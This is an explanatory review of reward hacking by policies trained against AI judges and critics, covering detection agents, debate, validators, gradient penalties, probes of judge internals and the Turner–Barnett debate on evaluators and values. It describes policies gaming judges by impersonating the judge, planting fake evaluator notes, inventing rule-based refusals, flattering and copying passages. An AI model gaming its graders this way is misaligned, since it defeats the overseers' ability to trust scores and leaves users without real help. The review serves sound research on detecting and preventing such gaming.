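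A second AI judge can be used to check results on any task. *MEMENTO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to process long texts, reports frequent reward hacking in early runs. It used Qwen3-14B as the training judge and the much larger Qwen3-235B to evaluate the results. However, two judges from the same model family may share flaws, and Zhou's policy produced errors that fooled judges from other families too.

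A benchmark with an AI judge can also miss damage that a stricter test reveals. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with an added bias toward self-praise, its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits.

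The *MEMENTO* developers also screened every training answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and withheld the reward if the screen detected hacking. Once a screen is part of the reward, training can teach the policy to get past it.

People can recognize an exploit reliably if they know what to look for. Five researchers on Wang's team labeled a given shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training the answer came from. Each pair of researchers agreed on 85% of the labels on average. Only one answer was labeled "absent" by one researcher and "dominant" by another.

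Finding an unknown exploit is harder, but counting simple features of the policy's answers can help. In the accidental case with GPT-4o in *When the Judge Gets Played*, 59% of the policy's answers to one set of questions contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained invented "Key context" sections, compared with at most 13%. Counts like these don't help with errors that readers find convincing, such as those in the study by Wen and colleagues.

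### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built an agent to find out when reward hacking began in CHERRL, their training environment with planted biases. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-plus, could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores from the whole run, but not the separate rubric score or the planted bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and wrote code to count how often the shortcut appeared. Then it searched for the step at which the count began to rise sharply.

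The table compares its estimates with the onsets that the researchers calculated from the hidden scores. The ranges show how far those onsets move under different thresholds. The last column is for a simpler monitor, which used the same model to read three answers, with their written reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps:

| Bias and task | Onset (range) | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
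| Closing phrases, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and about two thirds of the total error came from the three-part format, which spread slowly. Four of the six estimates fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. When the same Qwen model ran in Claude Code, a general coding agent, it was off by 33 steps on average, so the specialized tools seem to help. Each run cost about five cents in model fees.

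These figures measure how well the agent can tell, after a run, when an exploit appeared. The agent could see the late answers, where the shortcut was obvious, so it could be much less accurate as an early warning. All six runs contained hacking, so the rate of false alarms on healthy runs is unknown. Each run also had a single planted bias toward something visible in the text. The agent would have much less to count if a policy learned to make subtle mistakes in otherwise ordinary solutions.

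### Stopping early

A developer who knows when quality peaked can go back to a copy of the policy saved at that point. In Kenton's runs without debate, this would have preserved an accuracy of 72.6%, still 4.7 points below the 77.3% reached by training with rewards for correct answers. Going back undoes the later damage, but it doesn't teach the policy what it failed to learn because the judge was wrong. In the school mathematics experiments of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, accuracy barely rose at any point, so no saved copy would have been much more accurate than the original policy.

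The main difficulty is finding the peak without a reference judgment. The self-internalization gap came close to doing this for rubric rewards, but it can't detect what a rubric leaves out. An exposure audit before training can estimate when training will start to exploit a flaw, but only if the developer has thought to test for it.

### Debate

Kenton and colleagues looked for a training method that would keep quality near its peak, so that developers wouldn't need to choose when to stop. In their August 2026 study, the policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students.

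The policy played two roles, solver and opponent, with a different prompt for each. The solver reasoned privately and wrote a solution, which the opponent read and criticized briefly. The judge read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times, as it did without debate. The solver's reward was again the share of votes in its favor, and the opponent received the remaining share. Each role made up about half of each training batch.

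The opponent is supposed to point out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. Because it trains alongside the solver, it can also adapt when the solver finds a new way to fool the judge. A fixed judge alone can't adapt, and averaging eight of its votes didn't stop the solver from exploiting it in the runs without debate.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. In practice, it matters more that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak instead of falling, and that verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

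The solutions also differed with and without debate. Without debate, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or another participant. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the solver no longer impersonated the judge late in training, although it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

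The opponent wasn't always honest either. Some of its criticisms identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver.

Debate also needed a limit on the length of the opponent's criticisms. In early experiments without one, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced by instructions and a penalty, prevented this. At 150 words the opponent still turned to bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. But a short limit can also stop an honest opponent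 from explaining a subtle error.

### Debate with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could make up for a poor judge. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge faster when there was no debate. One criticism improved both the judge's correlation with the truth and the solver's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by the solver improved them further. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a single criticism. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

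The arguments were often bad. When there was only a criticism, the opponent invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could rebut the criticism, it answered in capital letters and made accusations against the opponent, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal.

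In another test, the solver was told to give a wrong answer. Training overrode this instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as with normal instructions. This is a mild test of bad intentions, since an instruction is easier to train away than a habit learned in earlier training.

Training the two roles together seems essential. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed model as the opponent, the results were no better than with the judge alone. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

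The evidence for debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the opponent exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. They attribute the difference in results partly to that study's easier problems, which left its policy little room to improve. Debate may also work better in mathematics than in other areas, because a judge can check a disputed calculation. When the dispute is over whether an essay is insightful or advice is kind, the judge may have to rely on how persuasive each side is.

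### An opponent whose claims are checked

An opponent can't win by bluffing if something other than the judge checks its claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an opponent name one fault that an answer probably contained, such as a false date in a biography, and an outside validator checked the claim. The opponent was rewarded if the fault was real, and the policy was rewarded if it wasn't. The opponent is an AI critic in that it chooses what to examine, but the validator decides the reward.

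For biographies, the validator was FactScore, a tool that checks statements against Wikipedia. When an 8B Qwen3 policy wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model gave 72.3%.

The researchers also tried freezing the opponent and, separately, replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. These are the average results per biography for a 4B policy:

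| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Opponent trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Opponent frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training against the frozen opponent gave the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the policy stated fewer facts. In programming, the policy also learned to evade a frozen opponent. The share of the frozen opponent's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for an opponent that kept training stayed above 39%.

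FactScore was both the validator and the reference judgment for the biographies, so a policy that exploited its errors would have looked better than it was. The programming results come from separate benchmarks, where the average score of the stronger starting model rose more modestly, from 55.1 to 56.6. The larger limitation is that the tasks that most need an AI critic have few checks like looking up a date of birth on Wikipedia or running a program to see whether it passes a test.

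### Combining several critics

If no outside check is available, a developer can require several critics to all accept an answer. This works well when the critics' errors are independent. If each of three critics accepts 10% of bad answers and they err independently, only 0.1% of bad answers get past all three. But if the second and third critics each accept 80% of the bad answers that the first accepts, 6.4% get through. Requiring agreement also means rejecting more good answers. If each critic independently rejects 10% of them, the group rejects 27%.

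Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization in one setting by using the lowest score from five reward models. But a majority vote of five AI judges did little to help Yue and Vance's policies, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

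### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Another approach changes how the policy trains and leaves the critic as it is. Some exploits depend on exact details, such as a particular arrangement of brackets around a wrong answer, and a small change removes the high score. If real quality changes gradually between similar answers, such an isolated high score is probably an error by the critic.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer the policy away from such peaks by maximizing

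$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

J is the policy's average score, and its gradient ∇J measures how steeply the score changes as the policy's weights change. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training toward weights where small changes make little difference to the score.

The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school math problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and gave each solution a score from 1 to 5. These are the policies' accuracies on test problems:

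| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Correct answers, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage and did better than a KL penalty, perhaps because it doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point. It also adds little to training time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took more than seven seconds.

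A growing gradient can also be a warning sign. In the runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as reward hacking began, and a developer can monitor its size without knowing any correct answers.

Both uses depend on exploits being narrow. A judge that prefers long or confident answers will probably still prefer them when the wording changes, so the region of high scores may be broad and flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then lead a policy toward the exploit, and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't observe this, but their one test on general requests can't rule it out, because GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results.

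### Fixing flaws one at a time

Once developers know what the exploit is, they can correct the critic. Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject empty answers, and Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their critic's principles to discourage harsh replies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps a list of penalties for a judge to check and adds to it as new exploits appear. A second prompt removes overlapping entries so that the same behavior isn't penalized twice.

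A correction covers only the exploits that someone has found. Rubric Dropout hides some criteria at each step, which doesn't require knowing the exploit, but this only slowed the decline.

Penalizing one symptom can also make another worse. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. AI judges often score such answers on how faithful they are to the documents. Nagori trained the policies on easily computed measures of word overlap, meant to stand in for the judges' criteria, rather than on the judges themselves. The policies learned to copy passages word for word. With a cleaning step alone, the copy rate was 0.27. A format penalty, a common remedy for this kind of gaming, raised it to 0.99.

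A judge of faithfulness would rate the copied text highly because it matches the documents exactly. But on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, policies trained this way answered only 21% correctly on average, compared with 51% for the starting model, counting only answers that the policies stated themselves. Copying did the most harm when it replaced the answer. When a policy answered first, copying only added unnecessary text after the answer.

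One automated judge also returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of answers from the starting model. An average that leaves out the missing scores would hide part of the problem, so developers should track how many answers a judge fails to score.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar shift from one shortcut to another with a reward for faithfulness. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions and gave shorter answers with less content. A penalty for copying made the policy refuse most questions. Both penalties discouraged copying without making good answers easier to write.

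The proposed remedy is to give credit only for sentences that the policy writes itself, so copying earns none. Two AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from every other training method in the comparison, but rated them only about as good as the answers the model gave before training.

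## What does overoptimization reveal about the critic's understanding of values?

Overoptimization shows that a critic's score is unsafe to maximize, but it doesn't show that the critic misunderstands the values it applies. Some critics accept a bad answer but reject it when researchers ask for the verdict in another way. Others contain information that would have given a better verdict, but the score didn't use it. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from answers with a misleading style, and much less of it concerns values such as kindness or harmlessness.

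### Three explanations for a bad verdict

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rewarded invented refusals, such as a reply claiming that a rule prohibited the essay a user had asked for. Perhaps the judge has no real concept of helpfulness and only recognizes what approved replies tend to look like. Perhaps it has the concept, but the scoring prompt leads it to check whether the refusal follows the rule instead of whether the user got help. Or perhaps it judges ordinary replies well, and training found one of the rare replies it misjudges.

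Each explanation predicts something different if researchers vary the conditions:

| Explanation | Another question | More reasoning | A warning | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic lacks the concept | Still wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong, or good answers rejected too | Don't separate good answers from bad |
| The score doesn't use the concept | Often right | Often right | Often right | Separate them better than the score does |
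| The critic fails on selected answers | Right until training targets the new question | Exploits take longer to find | Right until the policy finds another exploit | May separate them until training targets this signal too |

The explanations can overlap. A policy might try thousands of answers and find one that the critic overrates because the critic's score doesn't reflect a concept the critic has.

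### Asking for the verdict in another way

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, frontier models preferred the trained policy's medical answers only when they applied the rubric, which suggests that the rubric score left out something they understood. But the policy wasn't trained on their judgments of overall quality. If it had been, it might have found answers that fooled the same models without a rubric.

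Zhou ran a more controlled test in July 2026. A Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters answered school math problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. Training then paired answers the judge had accepted with answers it had rejected, and made the accepted ones more probable. The policy had to use a format that discouraged reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to catch.

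Zhou also compared every final answer with the known solution and kept this check out of the judge's prompt and the training. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the known solutions instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy rose by about three points. So the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the earlier widening.

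The distance between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

Here a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In these runs that limit was about 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy started at about 84%, which left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, and the gap reached only 9 points.

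Zhou then put the question to the same judge in several ways. The table gives the share of the trained policy's wrong answers that it accepted:

| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the answer is correct | 89% |
| Recompute the answer, and reject it if uncertain | 72% |
| Write down its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

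(The last figure comes from the full test set and the others from a subset of 128 problems.)

The judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the ability to catch most of the errors. If it had solved each problem independently and accepted only matching answers, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, at most 7% of the time. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers even when Zhou told it to recompute, so the answer in front of it must have influenced its calculation.

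Zhou's conclusion that a judge shown an answer scores its plausibility rather than its correctness is too strong for ordinary answers. In one run, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones before training, so its verdicts carried some information about correctness. After training, it still accepted about 96% of correct answers, but also 91% of wrong ones. Training had selected errors that the judge couldn't tell from correct work, which fits the explanation that critics fail on selected answers.

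Committing to an answer first helps only a judge that can do the task. Zhou also had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 problems and compared their approval with the results of hidden tests. With an 8B judge, committing first cut the gap between approval and success from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. The smaller judge seems to have lacked the ability to solve the problems, so changing the question could not elicit it.

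### From correct answers to good ones

It is unclear how far Zhou's result applies to values. A math problem has one correct final answer, so a judge can commit to an answer and compare others with it. Two good replies to a grieving friend may not share a sentence, and a judge that rejected every reply unlike its own would reject most of the good ones. Zhou acknowledges that the method needs answers that a program can match. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but policies can exploit rubrics too.

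The method also assumes that the judge and the policy rarely make the same mistake. This is plausible in mathematics, because there are many ways to get a wrong number. But two models trained on similar text may well share a mistake about values, such as treating constant reassurance as kindness. A judge that committed to its own reply first would then approve the same mistake in the policy's reply.

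The answer's influence on the judge probably does carry over. If the judge had first planned its own response to the essay request, it would presumably have planned an essay, and might then have noticed that the policy hadn't written one.

### Reasoning and warnings

The judges in Liu and colleagues' study were harder to exploit when they reasoned more. But the reference judge still rewarded the invented refusals at its highest reasoning setting, even after a warning against them, so the wording of the original prompt can't be the whole explanation.

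In this exploit, the policy refused the request, wrote a line marking the end of its response, and then added text that looked like an evaluator's approving note and a list of the platform's rules. The judge may have mistaken this text for instructions from someone else. If so, it failed to keep track of who wrote what, but may still have understood helpfulness.

Warning AI judges against ordinary biases helps a little. When Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, told six judges to ignore the length and position of answers, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. A small classifier that read the judges' internal states reached 68.2% on the same items, so the warning produced less than half of the classifier's improvement.

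A judge's explanation of its verdict doesn't reliably show what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached irrelevant labels to answers, such as "expert" or a date of 1950, and checked whether the judge's justification mentioned them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to labels for the author's gender and race. Both studies are about biases that judges don't acknowledge. A judge can therefore praise an answer's clarity when a label changed the verdict, and its denial that it fell for a trick is weak evidence that it didn't.

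### Looking inside the critic

Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier is called a probe. It learns from human labels to predict the right verdict from a network's internal activity, without changing the network. If a probe is much more accurate than the judge's own verdict, the judge contains relevant information that its verdict doesn't reflect.

The largest difference came from LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better. Fifty judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, below chance, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Length explains some of the probes' success, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

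Data closer to human values gave a different result:

| Benchmark | Judges' verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2, mixed tasks | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness | 58.2% | 55.5% |

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the probes were slightly less accurate than the judges' verdicts, so they gave no evidence of better judgments in the judges' internal representations. The low scores don't show that the judges lacked these concepts, because people often disagree about such pairs and some of the labels may be wrong. Probes also gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as many critics do in training, but this test used only 80 human scores in each of two datasets.

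A successful probe doesn't prove that the judge had reached the correct verdict, since the probe may combine information that the judge never combined. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the information the probes found. They also removed the part of the judges' internal states that carries the preference for length. This eliminated the bias but didn't improve agreement with human labels, as it should have if the bias had been overriding a correct verdict.

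*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful. In three open models, the researchers found directions in the internal states along which such cues shifted the score. Adding the shift to an answer without a cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from one with a cue restored the original score. The judges therefore still contained the assessment they would have given without the cue. The researchers compared scores with and without cues but didn't check them against the truth, so that assessment could have been wrong.

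A wrong verdict can also come from a badly placed cutoff. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could tell if a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered yes in all 1,200 cases, although half the conclusions were invalid. But its preference for yes over no was stronger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one about 89% of the time, and moving the cutoff between yes and no raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe of its internal states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 96% of the time, so most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the output probabilities.

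The same method can also detect when a model really doesn't know the answer. When Villuri and colleagues asked a model to track an ant along paths too long for the model to follow, both the output probabilities and the probe were close to chance. However, a misplaced cutoff can't explain Zhou's result. Training had damaged the ranking itself, so none of the cutoffs that Zhou tried separated the trained policy's errors from its correct answers.

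The most relevant evidence from inside a critic comes from answers that a policy produced while exploiting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined answers that a reward model scored highly. Genuine and exploitative answers had overlapping scores but separated clearly along one direction in the model's internal states. The sycophancy result is more informative because it compared 32 genuine answers with 74 exploitative ones, while the programming result had only 2 genuine answers to 303 exploitative ones. It suggests that the reward model's internal states contained a sign of flattery that was not reflected in its score.

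Evidence that a reward model registers an answer as unusual doesn't show that it recognizes the answer as bad. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that exploitative answers were outliers inside its reward models across 15 datasets, but an original and excellent answer might be an outlier too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that overoptimized and normal answers produced different internal states, and gives the example of a reward model that had learned to favor apologies. An answer full of apologies contains different words from a normal one, so some internal difference is likely whether or not the model understands that the apologies are pointless.

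### Must a good evaluator survive unlimited search?

Suppose a critic judges values as well as a thoughtful person does on every ordinary answer, but gives top marks to a few strange, bad answers. Philosophically minded AI researchers disagree about whether such a critic is a good model of human values.

One side holds that the critic's understanding of values was never good enough. On this view, a usable model of values must tell a machine what to aim for, and a machine that aims well will find whatever the model rates highest. If that option is bad, the machine will choose it, however accurate the other ratings are. If the model wildly overrates one option in a million, a search through ten options has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such an error, but a search through ten million will almost certainly find one.

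The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that strong search will defeat any realistic evaluator, but calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). An agent that cares only about an evaluator's output has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. In posts from that year, Turner argues that this would happen even with simple goals, such as making diamonds or petting dogs. If so, failure under strong search reveals little about whether an evaluator understands something as complicated as human values.

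Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher when they involve the teacher. Eventually he may find meaningless behavior that earns an enormous rating. The second child has no reason to look for it, because meaningless behavior wouldn't count as working hard.

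On this account, a person's values guide the search for plans rather than being its target. Someone who loves candy looks for candy, not for the experience that would most strongly trigger that love, and avoids situations that would confuse the desire. Values can then be imperfect without being exploited. For example, one student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably still do well at school.

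Some people objected that this argument compares a flawed evaluator with a perfectly instilled value. In practice, they said, training might give an agent a slightly wrong value, which it would pursue competently against people's wishes. Turner answered that small flaws matter less in values than in evaluators, since an agent doesn't search for flaws in its own values. Others objected that the argument applies mainly to simple evaluators that never change, and that a better evaluator could learn from new cases and give lower scores to plans that look suspicious.

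The dispute only partly concerns training against AI critics. Turner was writing about what a finished agent wants, and excluded using an evaluator to train one. In GRPO, a policy can learn an exploit without wanting a high score. Even a policy with good values could learn one if it happened to write the exploit and the critic rewarded it. Good values might make the policy less likely to write the exploit in the first place, which would lower the exposure that Lyu and colleagues measured. The o3 checkpoints that followed their beliefs about the grader behaved more like the child who wants high ratings.

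### Can language models already judge values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made part of the problem easier. The piece is mainly about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned about advanced AI. Barnett attributes two separate worries to its researchers: that people couldn't write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and that they couldn't make an AI care about such a function.

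The first worry appears in a story by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. A man wants his mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be farther from its center, and the wish comes true in a way that ignores her safety. People also care about her health and many other things they wouldn't think to mention. Barnett points out that GPT-4 usually understood such unstated intentions and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and use its answers to approximate a function for human values. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

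MIRI's researchers replied that understanding values had never been the main difficulty. In a passage Barnett quotes, Nate Soares says most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal. On this view, a system that judges values perfectly may still pursue something else.

Another reply, more relevant to AI critics, is that it is easy to know that a woman in labor needs an ambulance if her car has a flat tire, but hard to find concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can. Overoptimization supports this view, because a critic can prefer the kind response in nearly every ordinary pair and still reward a policy that, after enough training, tells every hostile user that they are valued.

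Barnett's definition equates a function that closely matches human judgment with one that a machine can optimize safely. The experiments with AI critics show that a function can come close to matching human judgment and still fail when a machine optimizes it. Barnett anticipates a demand for more than human-level judgment, and considers it unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI had written earlier. That may be a fair criticism of MIRI, but human-level judgment may still not be enough for a critic that has to score millions of answers from a policy trained to get high scores from it.

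Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett mostly means the judgments people give when asked. Some replies assume a more demanding meaning, roughly what people would value after learning more and thinking for much longer. A language model's good answers to moral questions are evidence that it understands people's ordinary judgments, but much weaker evidence that it understands what they would value after that reflection.

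*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* also relies on the claim that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Turner rejects this claim for cases where the producer knows how the evaluator works and aims at its weaknesses. Zhou's judge is a clear example, since it could solve the problems more easily than it could reject the selected wrong answers.

### Flattery works on people too

Falling for flattery or a persuasive falsehood doesn't show that a person lacks values. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the readers whom the policies misled presumably cared about the truth throughout. The mother in Turner's example cares about her child's education even while a crush distorts her ratings. Similarly, a critic that rewards empty reassurance might still have a sound concept of kindness.

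We infer that these people have values from what they do besides giving ratings. Someone who learns that a compliment was a sales technique usually feels cheated, withdraws their approval and is warier next time. A critic with fixed weights can't become warier. It judges the thousandth invented refusal the same way as the first unless someone changes its instructions, and with gpt-oss-120b even that didn't help. We can also observe little about a critic besides its verdicts, so bad verdicts count for more against it than they would against a person.

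The kinds of error also differ. Wen's readers were short of time and faced misleading evidence, whereas one of Lyu's judges accepted a single opening brace as the solution to most of its math problems. If a person did that, we would have good reason to doubt their understanding of mathematics, or at least their attention. But nobody has tried tens of thousands of answers on one person and kept whatever worked, so people may have equally strange undiscovered weaknesses.

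The comparison also confuses understanding a value with holding it. A critic only needs to apply the value correctly, as a judge can apply a law without agreeing with it. So evidence that a critic cares about kindness would not show that its scores are safe to train on. A mother who cares deeply about her child's education still creates a bad incentive for the child if flattery raises the ratings she gives.
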